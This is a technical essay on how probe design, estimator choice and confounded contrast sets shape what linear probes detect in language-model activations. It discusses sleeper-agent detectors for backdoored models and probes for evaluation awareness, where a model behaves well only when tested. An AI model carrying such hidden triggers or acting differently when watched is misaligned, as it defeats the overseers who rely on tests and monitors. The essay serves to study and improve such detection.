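# How probe design and control conditions change what linear probes detect in model activations

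## What a linear probe measures and which choices shape it

A linear probe is a tool for reading a concept from the internal state of a neural network. The concept might be deception, the truth of a statement, or whether the model is being tested. Researchers run the network on examples with and without the concept, record its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and look for a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. They can then measure how far a new input's activations lie along that direction and use the result as a reading of the concept. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

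Much of the current interest in linear probes comes from AI safety. A language model's output can be false or misleading, and probing its activations would provide a second source of evidence.

### Activations, layers and positions

Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model common in probing experiments, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

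hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l. Attn is the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, and h′ₗ is the vector once the attention module has made its addition. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the value of the vector at one layer for one token. A prompt of 200 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore yields 6,400 activations, and whoever builds a probe has to decide which of them to look at.

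*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) offers a reason to expect linear probes to find features, which is that the transformer's own components read the residual stream largely through linear maps (matrix multiplications). The paper proves that any feature such a map can recover must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. This proof assumes that the feature is linearly recoverable, so it doesn't show that any particular feature is. The paper also reports an experiment in which a small transformer was trained on modular division with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, because the activations can contain information that a linear probe misses.

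### One probe from prompts to score

Barez and colleagues describe a detector by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) that illustrates the whole procedure. It targets a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful policy that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2024. The contrast set consists of pairs of short prompts. In each pair, the same question, such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, gets the answer "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. The researchers record the activation at the final token of every prompt. The difference between the average "yes" activation and the average "no" activation is the probe direction u. For a new prompt with activation h, the concept reading is the projection h·u, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. These readings separated prompts with the trigger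 from prompts without it with an AUROC of over 99%, although the contrast set contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it needs no threshold, and a probe can't raise it by always predicting the more common class. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) took activations from a model's written-out reasoning, copied each one into a run in which the model answers directly, and trained probes to predict whether the copy would produce the right answer. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, only 17% of activations did so on average. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.84, whereas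 a probe that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, it hardly distinguishes a good separation from an enormous one. The statistic d-prime does:

d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / s

Here m₊ and m₋ are the mean readings of the two groups and s is the standard deviation within each group. If both groups are normally distributed with standard deviation s, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

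Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. For vectors a and b, it is their dot product divided by both lengths, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Researchers use it to compare one probe with another, and to measure how closely an activation aligns with a concept's direction, regardless of the activation's length.

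### Two ways to build the direction

The sleeper-agent detector uses the difference of class means,

w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two groups. There is nothing to optimise. The other usual construction is logistic regression, which models the probability that an activation h belongs to the positive group as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and searches for the weights w and offset b that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights.

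One might expect the two to land on roughly the same direction. In general they do not, and the reason takes only a few lines. Suppose each group follows a normal distribution, with different means but the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The log of the ratio between the two densities at h is then

(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

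because the terms quadratic in h are identical for both groups and cancel. The best possible classifier puts a threshold on this quantity, so its direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), the inverse covariance times the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds this same direction when the covariances are equal and the data unlimited. It coincides with the plain mean difference only in special cases, for example when all coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally.

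Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, worked out the consequences for brain imaging, where researchers often took a large classifier weight as a sign that a brain region takes part in a task. Their example has two measurement channels, with class means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second channel carries no information about the class. The covariance matrix has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying its inverse by the mean difference gives a direction proportional to (1, 2), so the best classifier puts twice as much weight on the second channel as on the first. Noise pushes the two channels in opposite directions, so adding the second cancels much of the noise in the first. The following figures come from those means and that matrix, with each direction scaled to length 1.

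| Direction | Gap between means | Standard deviation | d′ | AUROC | Cosine with mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the mean difference | 3.00 | 1.01 | 2.97 | 0.982 | 1.00 |
| (1, 2), the best classifier | 1.34 | 0.29 | 4.63 | 0.9995 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1), the second channel alone | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The best classifier loses more than half of the gap between the groups, but it still separates them best because it removes an even larger share of the noise. Its weights are chosen to extract the signal, so they depend on both the signal and everything that interferes with it. Haufe and colleagues call such a vector a filter and distinguish it from a pattern, which shows where the signal is present. For a single filter w, they recover the pattern, up to scale, as Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes combined. In the example, this gives (1,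 0), the difference between the class means. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the idea to artificial networks and shows that with two classes the pattern is the difference between the class means. Mehrafarin and Konstas give this as their reason for building directions from class means instead of their own probes' weights.

Different probe methods can find nearly orthogonal directions in a language model, even when each direction separates the outcomes. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, and built probes to predict which of the two it would follow. They used the mean difference, the same difference corrected by multiplying it by the inverse covariance, and logistic regression. All three separated the outcomes, but the average cosine was only 0.022 between the mean difference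 and its corrected version, and 0.069 between the mean difference and logistic regression. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. The corrected difference and logistic regression should coincide in theory, but their cosine was only 0.296. Limited data is a likely reason, since the researchers fitted logistic regression to only 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions.

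The mean difference captures whatever differs on average between the two groups of prompts in the contrast set, which may not be only the concept. It does have an advantage when the data change, because the correction by Σ⁻¹ is fitted to the noise in the prompts used to compute it, and new prompts may have different noise. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the correction only to test data from the same dataset and use the plain difference otherwise.

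### Decodable, represented, used

If a probe scores well on held-out examples, this suggests at minimum that the information is decodable, meaning that a linear readout can recover the label from the activations. Even this conclusion requires checking how much the probe could have learned by itself, for example with a control task that uses arbitrary labels. Decodability requires only that something in the activations correlates with the label.

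A stronger claim is that the model represents the concept itself, so that the direction tracks the concept and not a correlated property. In Marks and Tegmark's set of true and false sentences placing cities in countries, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a probe trained on these sentences could be detecting probable text. Inserting "not" into the sentences changes the correlation to −0.63, because the model's likeliest continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France". Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe on non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings. It was accurate on a set of Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some sets where the two diverge. The probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, which is decent evidence that they detect more than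 plausibility. They could still be detecting some other correlated property, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

A perfect score for separating two behavioural conditions shows that the model's internal state differs between the two sets of prompts, but the score alone does not establish that this difference is the behaviour the conditions are named after. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) claims that such a score means the internal state "already encodes the distinction without any ambiguity", which is justified only if "the distinction" means whatever separates the prompts. The same caution applies to the sleeper-agent result. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that prompts with and without the trigger form clusters so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, an AUROC of over 99% is little evidence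 that this particular direction represents danger.

A probe can recover information that later layers never use, and Barez and colleagues note that this information can be left over from earlier processing. Testing whether the model uses it requires intervening on the activations. Marks and Tegmark found that directions with very similar accuracy differed widely in how much they changed the model's answers when added to its activations.

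How much a researcher needs to know about what a probe detects depends on how the probe will be used. Barez and colleagues argue that detection is enough for a safety filter. That seems right as long as the concept stays correlated with the features that usually accompany it. A probe that relies on one of those features will fail once the correlation breaks, and this failure can't be predicted from the probe's original score.

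### What the designer decides

The first choices that shape a probe are the prompts and the comparison group. Since w = μ₊ − μ₋, changing the negative group changes the direction even if the positive examples stay the same. A deception probe whose negative group is honest answers to the same questions measures something different from one whose negative group is unrelated text.

The choice of token position also affects what a probe measures. Marks and Tegmark read the activation at the full stop that ends each statement. When they used the last word instead, the main variation in the data sometimes came from the word itself, and statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. Other researchers avoid choosing a position by pooling activations, usually by averaging them over many tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*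 (2026) uses such averages for deception and sycophancy. Averaging reduces the effect of single tokens' peculiarities, but it also weakens any signal that is present at only one position.

The choice of layer can reverse a probe's result. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements about cities separate along one direction when plain and another when negated. These directions are opposite in early layers, perpendicular in later ones, and aligned later still. Researchers who try 32 layers and report the best one will also overstate the score unless they use separate data to choose the layer.

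Pooling and the choice of estimator also affect how much a direction changes when the data change. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports a test in which researchers split their topics into halves, built a direction from each half and used the cosine between the two to measure their agreement. For English text in the model E2B, with last-token activations, agreement was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for logistic-regression weights. With averaged activations, it fell to 0.724 and 0.182. For Yoruba, neither estimator gave a reproducible direction (0.105 and −0.016). The researchers did not repeat the comparison at layers chosen to suit logistic regression, so these numbers may somewhat overstate its disadvantage.

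The last choice is the baseline, the score that counts as detecting nothing. For two equally common classes, the natural baseline is guessing, which scores 0.5. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a stricter one, a classifier given no activations, only the type of instruction in conflict, the style of the wording, and which instruction came from whom. It reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.80. Their best probe, the corrected mean difference, reached 0.97. The plain mean difference peaked at 0.81, which is well above guessing but only 0.01 above the classifier that used no activations.

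## Contrast sets in which the concept and the format vary together

A contrast set should contain two groups of prompts that differ only in the concept, but researchers often take the two groups from different sources. To build a probe for whether a model is being tested, they might compare questions from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with requests that people typed into a chatbot. Many of the benchmark questions also have lettered answer options, and most have a more regular layout and a more neutral tone than the chat requests. The difference between the two groups' average activations therefore includes these differences in format and tone as well as the difference in whether the model is being tested.

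### How a confound changes the direction

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The concept raises the first by 1, and a benchmark format raises the second by 3. In the contrast set they always occur together, so the positive prompts average (1, 3), the negative prompts average (0, 0), and the mean-difference direction is (1, 3). The positive average scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 on this direction and the negative average scores 0, so a threshold halfway between them is 5. A prompt that has the concept without the format lies at (1, 0) and scores 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1, so the probe wrongly classifies it as negative. A prompt that has the format without the concept lies at (0, 3) and scores 0 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 9, so the probe wrongly classifies it as positive.

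The format moves the activations three times as far as the concept does, but it counts nine times as much in the score because the size of each shift affects both the activation and the probe's direction. If the concept and the format shift activations by a and b along perpendicular directions, they contribute a² and b² to the score.

The probe's score on the contrast set does not reveal the problem. The table compares the confounded direction with the correct one when each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The "crossed" prompts contain all four combinations of concept and format in equal numbers.

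| Direction | Score, concept only | Score, format only | AUROC, confounded prompts | AUROC, crossed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The wrong direction looks much better than the right one when the test prompts share the confound, as held-out prompts from the same dataset do.

Building the probe from crossed prompts removes the format component from its direction. Half of the positive prompts and half of the negative prompts now have the format, so the positive prompts average (1, 1.5) and the negative prompts average (0, 1.5). The difference between these averages is (1, 0).

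Even a partial confound can strongly affect the probe direction. If a share p of the positive prompts and a share q of the negative prompts are in benchmark format, the direction is (1, 3(p − q)), and the format alone contributes 9(p − q) to the score. This matches the concept's contribution once p − q reaches 1/9, for example when 55.6% of the positives and 44.4% of the negatives are in benchmark format.

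In such partly confounded data, multiplying the mean difference by the inverse covariance reduces the format's weight relative to the concept's. Take p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.1. Because the format varies within each group, it adds 9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81 to the variance of the second coordinate. The correction therefore divides the format's entry by 0.91 and the concept's entry by 0.1. A format-only prompt then scores 0.79 times as much as a concept-only prompt, compared with 7.2 times on the plain mean difference. But when every positive prompt has the format and no negative prompt does, the format doesn't vary within either group. The correction then divides both entries by 0.1, so the direction stays at (1, 3).

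### Evaluation awareness and the benchmark format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) looked for this problem in probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. This ability matters for safety because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them without being safe. Earlier researchers had trained probes on benchmark questions and chat requests and taken high accuracy as evidence that models represent the difference between testing and deployment.

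Devbunova crossed the context of a prompt (test or real use) with its format (benchmark-style or free-form). The benchmark-style tests were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The free-form tests were the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning. The free-form real requests were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. To make benchmark-style real requests, Devbunova used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to sort the ShareGPT requests by the kind of reasoning they needed and rewrite the suitable ones as benchmark questions, with instructions to preserve the task and not to mention any evaluation.

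Length was an obvious confound, since the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the chat requests 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of chat requests for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each group. The matching covered only these two groups, so the rewritten requests remained slightly longer and the dialogue turns shorter.

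The probes were logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token. One was trained in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from chat requests. The other was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Usual probe | Crossed probe |
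|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | test | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First turns of MuTual dialogues | test | free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | real use | free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests in benchmark format | real use | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe behaves like the direction (1, 3), classifying prompts with the format alone as positive and prompts with the concept alone as negative. Probes at other layers gave nearly the same result, classifying 94.3% to 94.6% of the rewritten requests as evaluation.

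Two further checks suggest that the layout is responsible. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat requests in an academic tone but left them free-form, the usual probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. Devbunova also found that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers in some of the benchmark-style rewrites. With these answers present, the probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Removing them raised the figure to 94–95%.

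The 94.5% figure may not be an error rate. People seldom ask a chatbot for help by typing a question with four lettered options, so a model that receives one can reasonably infer that it is being tested, wherever the question came from. The experiment labels a prompt by its origin, but the model receives only the text. The result therefore shows that the usual probe follows format, but not whether the model uses format as evidence of a test. Devbunova claims only that probes trained on the usual contrast fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that it is absent.

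### Whether the crossed probe detects context or sources

After crossed training, the share of rewritten requests classified as evaluation fell to 7.2%, and Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the underlying concept. But Devbunova pooled the four groups and set aside 20% of the prompts for testing, so every test prompt came from a source the probe had already seen. A probe could score well by learning to recognize the four kinds of text and which label goes with each, without learning the concept.

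With four well-separated clusters in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can easily separate any two from the other two unless their centres lie in one plane. The prompts also contained plenty of cues that a probe could use. One model had written all the rewritten requests and may have left a recognisable style, and the dialogue turns were shorter than the other prompts. The crossed probe's result on the MuTual prompts is particularly suspicious, because it classified 100% of them as evaluation. Each prompt is only the opening turn of a dialogue, without the question about it, and contains little sign of a test. Devbunova calls these prompts an approximation. The perfect score is easier to explain if the probe had learned what MuTual dialogues look like.

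One could check this by training a probe to separate benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests from dialogue turns and rewritten requests, a grouping that matches neither context nor format. If activations contained only a shift for context plus a shift for format, the four centres would form a parallelogram, with each group at opposite corners. The two groups would then have the same midpoint, and no linear probe could separate them. If a probe did separate them, the activations would have to contain something specific to the sources, or to particular combinations of context and format, which the crossed probe could also have used.

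A more direct test is to hold out whole sources. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) does this for image models. Its linear probes predict the sex of jaguars and polar bears, and the test images come from an individual or a zoo absent from the training data, so memorising that animal or zoo can't help. For evaluation awareness, one would train on several benchmarks and several collections of chat requests, in both formats, and test on new ones. High accuracy on the new sources would mean that the probe detects something the sources have in common rather than their peculiarities. Devbunova's data don't allow much of this, because MuTual is the only source of free-form tests. Holding it out would leave only benchmark-format tests in the training data, so format would predict the label again.

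*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a held-out-source test. The researchers applied probe directions built from other contrastive prompts to Devbunova's four groups in ten versions of Google's Gemma models. The AUROC for context was between 0.63 and 0.75 at each model's best layer, which is probably optimistic because the researchers picked the layer on the same data. Averaged over all layers, the AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.60. The best layers follow no clear pattern. For example, in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the best layer was 2 in the base version and 47 in the version trained to follow instructions.

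These scores are far below those Devbunova obtained with familiar sources, but the studies also used different probes and models. Nayan and colleagues used mean differences averaged over tokens, while Devbunova used logistic regression at the last token. On another dataset, Nayan and colleagues found that a logistic probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 while a mean-difference probe stayed near chance. A logistic probe trained on outside data still needs to be tested on the four groups.

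That other dataset consists of questions that resemble either testing or deployment, and Nayan and colleagues use it to argue that the internal signal does not depend on format. They trained the logistic probe on the original questions and tested it on versions with extra text, such as a request to answer in a particular data format or a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though the model's own accuracy fell from 0.575 to 0.338. This shows that the probe tolerates added text, but both groups of questions received the same text, so the probe could still use any difference in format between them. Crossing the concept with the format would remove that difference.

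Nayan and colleagues also had models classify Devbunova's prompts. The best of 32 model runs had an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Devbunova's experiment, scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed prompts, and classified nearly everything in benchmark format as an evaluation. Across models, performance on transcripts did not predict performance on crossed prompts (rank correlation −0.18, not significant). Nayan and colleagues interpret the gap between probes and behaviour to mean that models contain information about context that they don't express in their answers. That is possible, but for Devbunova's crossed probe, the gap would also appear if the probe detected the prompts' sources.

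### Reasoning type in Qwen3-14B

New prompts could break the confound in Devbunova's experiment. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a confound afterwards, from data in which each type of reasoning had its own task format. They asked whether language models have distinct internal states for deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation). Researchers usually study these with a separate dataset for each, and Sahoo and colleagues deliberately did the same. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 tasks from LogiQA 2.0 as deduction, 250 from ARC-Challenge as induction and 250 from αNLI as abduction.

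A logistic probe on the last token of the input predicted the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. A probe for the source dataset necessarily reached 100% too, because each type of reasoning corresponded to one dataset. Sahoo and colleagues then described each task by its source, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They used ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) to predict the activations from this description, subtracted the prediction, and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing would give 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

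The fall to chance was guaranteed by the design. To see why, consider ordinary regression on the source alone. The prediction that minimises the squared error for a source is the average activation of that source, h̄ₖ. What remains of activation hᵢ is

rᵢ = hᵢ − h̄ₖ

and the average of these remainders is zero in every source. Each source is also one reasoning type, so the average is zero in every reasoning type, and the mean-difference direction between any two types is the zero vector. Adding option count and response length to the regression doesn't change this.

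Logistic regression also fails, giving every task the same prediction. When all its weights are zero, the slope of its loss depends only on the difference between the class means, which is zero here. Because the loss is convex, zero weights minimize it. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients slightly, so it doesn't fully remove the class means. With source as the only predictor, 250 tasks per source and a penalty of 1, about 0.4% of each source's distance from the overall average would remain.

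This would happen whatever Qwen3-14B represents. Even if one coordinate of its activations were 1 for deduction and 0 for everything else, that coordinate would also be 1 for tasks from LogiQA and 0 for all other tasks. The regression would predict it from the source and subtract it, and the probe would fall to chance.

Sahoo and colleagues are right that the confound makes 100% accuracy in this design no evidence of separate reasoning states. But their regression is no evidence against such states either, because "source" stands for everything that differs between the datasets, including reasoning type if the datasets differ in it as intended. They acknowledge in their limitations that regressing out source may remove "genuine signal alongside format information", and suggest removing only option count and response length instead. This would remove less, but the datasets would still differ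 in vocabulary and subject matter, which could explain high accuracy afterwards. Restricting the comparison to LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, already left accuracy nearly perfect.

Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, describe the same problem in scans of mouse skulls collected from many laboratories. Their network predicted which of 16 genetic labels each mouse had with 84.8% accuracy. Each label came from a single study, and a classifier that saw only each specimen's records, such as its study and genetic strain, reached 72.0%. Of the network's 20 errors, 18 confused labels that shared a study and strain. The errors looked biologically sensible because laboratories tend to study related genes together. Schuler and Schuler point out that a better model cannot remove this confounding, and that holding out a source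 does not help when it also removes a label. The same is true when each reasoning type comes from only one dataset.

### The other evidence about reasoning type

Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of answer options is right 33.3% of the time. This figure can't be correct as described. αNLI tasks have two options and the others have four, so a classifier could identify all 250 αNLI tasks, assign every other task to LogiQA, and be right on 500 of 750, or 66.7%. A classifier that predicts the same class every time would score 33.3%, which would happen if the code had recorded the same number of options for every task. The main result doesn't depend on this figure, since the source of a task determines how many options it has.

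The paper's other two analyses don't rely on the regression. In one, the researchers wrote a description of each of the three types of reasoning and used the cosine similarity of activations to compare the model's written-out reasoning with each description. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, which Sahoo and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on every task. But with 750 tasks, 42.5% is more than five standard errors above the chance level of 33.3%. The result could reflect a weak difference in reasoning, or a strong one that the handwritten descriptions capture poorly. The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions may have this flaw.

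The other analysis tests whether the separating directions affect the model's behaviour. Sahoo and colleagues steered the model by adding the difference between the mean activations of two reasoning types to its activations at layer 32 while it retried tasks it had got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of these tasks. In a control with 20 random directions of the same length, it solved an average of 31.7%. The p-value is (k + 1)/(20 + 1), where k is the number of random directions that did at least as well as the real one, so the reported value of 0.286 corresponds to k = 5.

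Random directions are a good control because any sufficiently large push can change a model's answers. But the experiment was too small to support a negative conclusion. It used at most 15 tasks, so 40% is about six correct answers. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which the real direction could have reached only by outperforming all of them. The direction itself is also a problem because it is a mean difference from fully confounded data. In the two-coordinate example, a step of length 1 along (1, 3) moves the concept coordinate by only 0.32 and the format coordinate by 0.95. We would expect a null result for such a direction even if the model had a separate direction for reasoning type and used it. Getting more answers right is also at best an indirect sign that the model has switched to another type of reasoning. The researchers measured these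 switches too and found them about as common with random directions.

### Matching, crossing and regression

Researchers who decode mental states from brain scans have dealt with confounds for longer than those who probe models. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) compared the usual remedies by trying to predict gender from brain structure in 217 people. Men have larger brains on average, so a classifier can succeed by measuring size and ignoring local differences in structure. Brain size alone gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 0.8, and the full scans gave up to about 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers wanted to know how well the scans would predict gender once the effect of brain size was removed.

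Matching means keeping a subset of examples in which the confound is equally distributed across the two groups. Snoek and colleagues dropped people until brain size no longer correlated significantly with gender, which removed 40–46% of the sample. In many of their analyses the classifier's score rose, although the smaller sample and the missing confound would both be expected to lower it. A simulation showed that this can happen because matching disproportionately removes the people whom the classifier finds difficult, which makes the remaining problem easier. In an example chosen to make the effect visible, the classifier was wrong on 75% of the rejected cases and 20% of the retained ones, and its accuracy rose from 0.589 to 0.801.

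The examples that survive matching can also be unrepresentative. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the case of predicting muscle strength. If researchers match men and women on strength, they lose most of the strongest and weakest people, so the training data lacks the ends of the range. Devbunova's length matching has a similar effect, because it favours chat requests that are unusually long. A more basic limit is that matching on one confound does not control for the others. The probe that classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation, for example, had been trained on Devbunova's length-matched data.

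Regression keeps all the examples and subtracts the part of each activation that the confound predicts. In the two-coordinate example, it removes the format coordinate completely. It also removes part of the concept coordinate, because format predicts the concept. If concept and format each occur in half of the prompts and have correlation r, the gap in the concept coordinate between prompts with and without the concept shrinks from 1 to 1 − r².

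| Correlation r | Mean-difference direction | Score, format only | Direction after regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | (1, 1.5) | 4.5 | (0.75, 0) |
| 0.8 | (1, 2.4) | 7.2 | (0.36, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 3) | 9 | (0, 0) |

Regression thus recovers the correct direction at any correlation below 1, although the signal weakens and noise matters more as the correlation rises. In the data of Snoek and colleagues, brain size and gender had a correlation of about 0.6, so some signal remained. No signal remains at a correlation of exactly 1, which was the correlation between reasoning type and source.

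Even with a moderate correlation, the result depends on when one does the regression. Snoek and colleagues first removed brain size from the whole dataset and then split it into training and test sets, as several earlier studies had done. The classifier scored below chance in many of their analyses, sometimes significantly. In a simulation with 1,000 noise features and a confound that matched the label perfectly, accuracy was 0%.

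An accuracy of 0% is strange because it means the classifier has found a perfect relationship and reversed it. This happens because the regression forces the class averages to be equal over the whole dataset. Suppose a class has ten examples and a feature averages zero over them. If the eight training examples average +0.1, the two test examples must average −0.4, so what the classifier learns about this class in training is the opposite of what is true of the test examples. With a thousand features, these small reversals add up until every prediction is wrong.

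The solution is to estimate the regression on the training examples alone and apply the same coefficients to the test examples. When Snoek and colleagues did this, accuracy was at chance on the simulated noise and about 70% for predicting gender, which was still above chance but below the score for brain size alone. Later studies have used this procedure, including *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*. It would not have helped in the experiment on reasoning types, because source and label were identical there, so the regression would have made the class averages equal in the training examples and left the probe nothing to learn.

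Researchers also risk regressing out something that the concept itself causes, and response length may be an example. If deduction takes more steps than induction, its responses will be longer because of the reasoning, so removing length also removes part of the difference the probe is meant to detect. Linear regression also removes only linear traces of a confound, which matters less for linear probes than for more flexible classifiers.

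Snoek and colleagues conclude that regression within the training data is the only one of these methods that works, and they extend their criticism of matching to studies that balance the groups in advance. This seems too pessimistic for language models. Neuroscientists can't produce a person with a different brain size, so they have to leave people out to balance the groups. Someone who builds a contrast set can write the missing prompts, so they have no reason to discard the difficult ones. Crossing the concept and the format also works when their original correlation is 1, where regression fails. However, the new prompts may introduce a new confound, such as the style of the model that wrote them, and crossing balances only the properties the researcher thought of. Using several writers and several sources for each combination would reduce the first problem. Researchers can check for the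 second by comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only surface features of the text, as *Excess Separability* (2026) requires.

When researchers can't create new examples, they can still compare examples within a source. Sahoo and colleagues suggest this for future work, with probes for different kinds of reasoning within LogiQA. The effect on a score can be large. Schuler and Schuler also trained a network to distinguish mutant mice from normal ones, and it had an AUROC of 0.927 overall. The AUROC was 0.992 among mice from studies that contributed only one of the two groups, where the study alone determined the answer, but 0.729 among mice from studies that contributed both. The 0.729 is still not a pure within-study comparison, because it pools nine studies and most of the pairs of mice compared come from different ones.

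## How the wording of the prompts changes the score

Even a contrast set with balanced formats has to signal the concept through its wording. To build a probe for evaluation awareness, a researcher writes some text that presents a task as a test and some that presents it as real use, and there are many ways to write each. Published papers report the resulting score as a fact about the model, and some compare it across models. Both uses are justified only if other reasonable wordings would have given similar scores.

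Much of this work follows Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They built mean-difference probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from six contrast sets and tested them on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) labeled "testing" or "deployment". The best probe from each set had an AUROC between 0.642 and 0.829. The choice of contrast set mattered a good deal even for a single model, although the six sets differed in much more than wording and some drew on SAD itself. For their later experiments, they chose a set of questions such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter for "yes" and once by the letter for "no", and the probe's direction is the average difference between the activations at the two letters.

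Two later studies used these 203 questions and disagreed on whether evaluation awareness increases with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported a "clear power-law scaling", with more awareness in larger models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Across all 11 models, Manek's published scores correlate at about −0.55 with the logarithm of model size.

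The score in these comparisons is the largest distance from guessing at any layer:

score = maximum over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

The score runs from 0 to 0.5. Researchers take the absolute value because they can't predict which end of the direction the test prompts will fall on. They build the direction at the answer letter but test it on an average over all tokens of a prompt.

### Thirty-six framings around the same tasks

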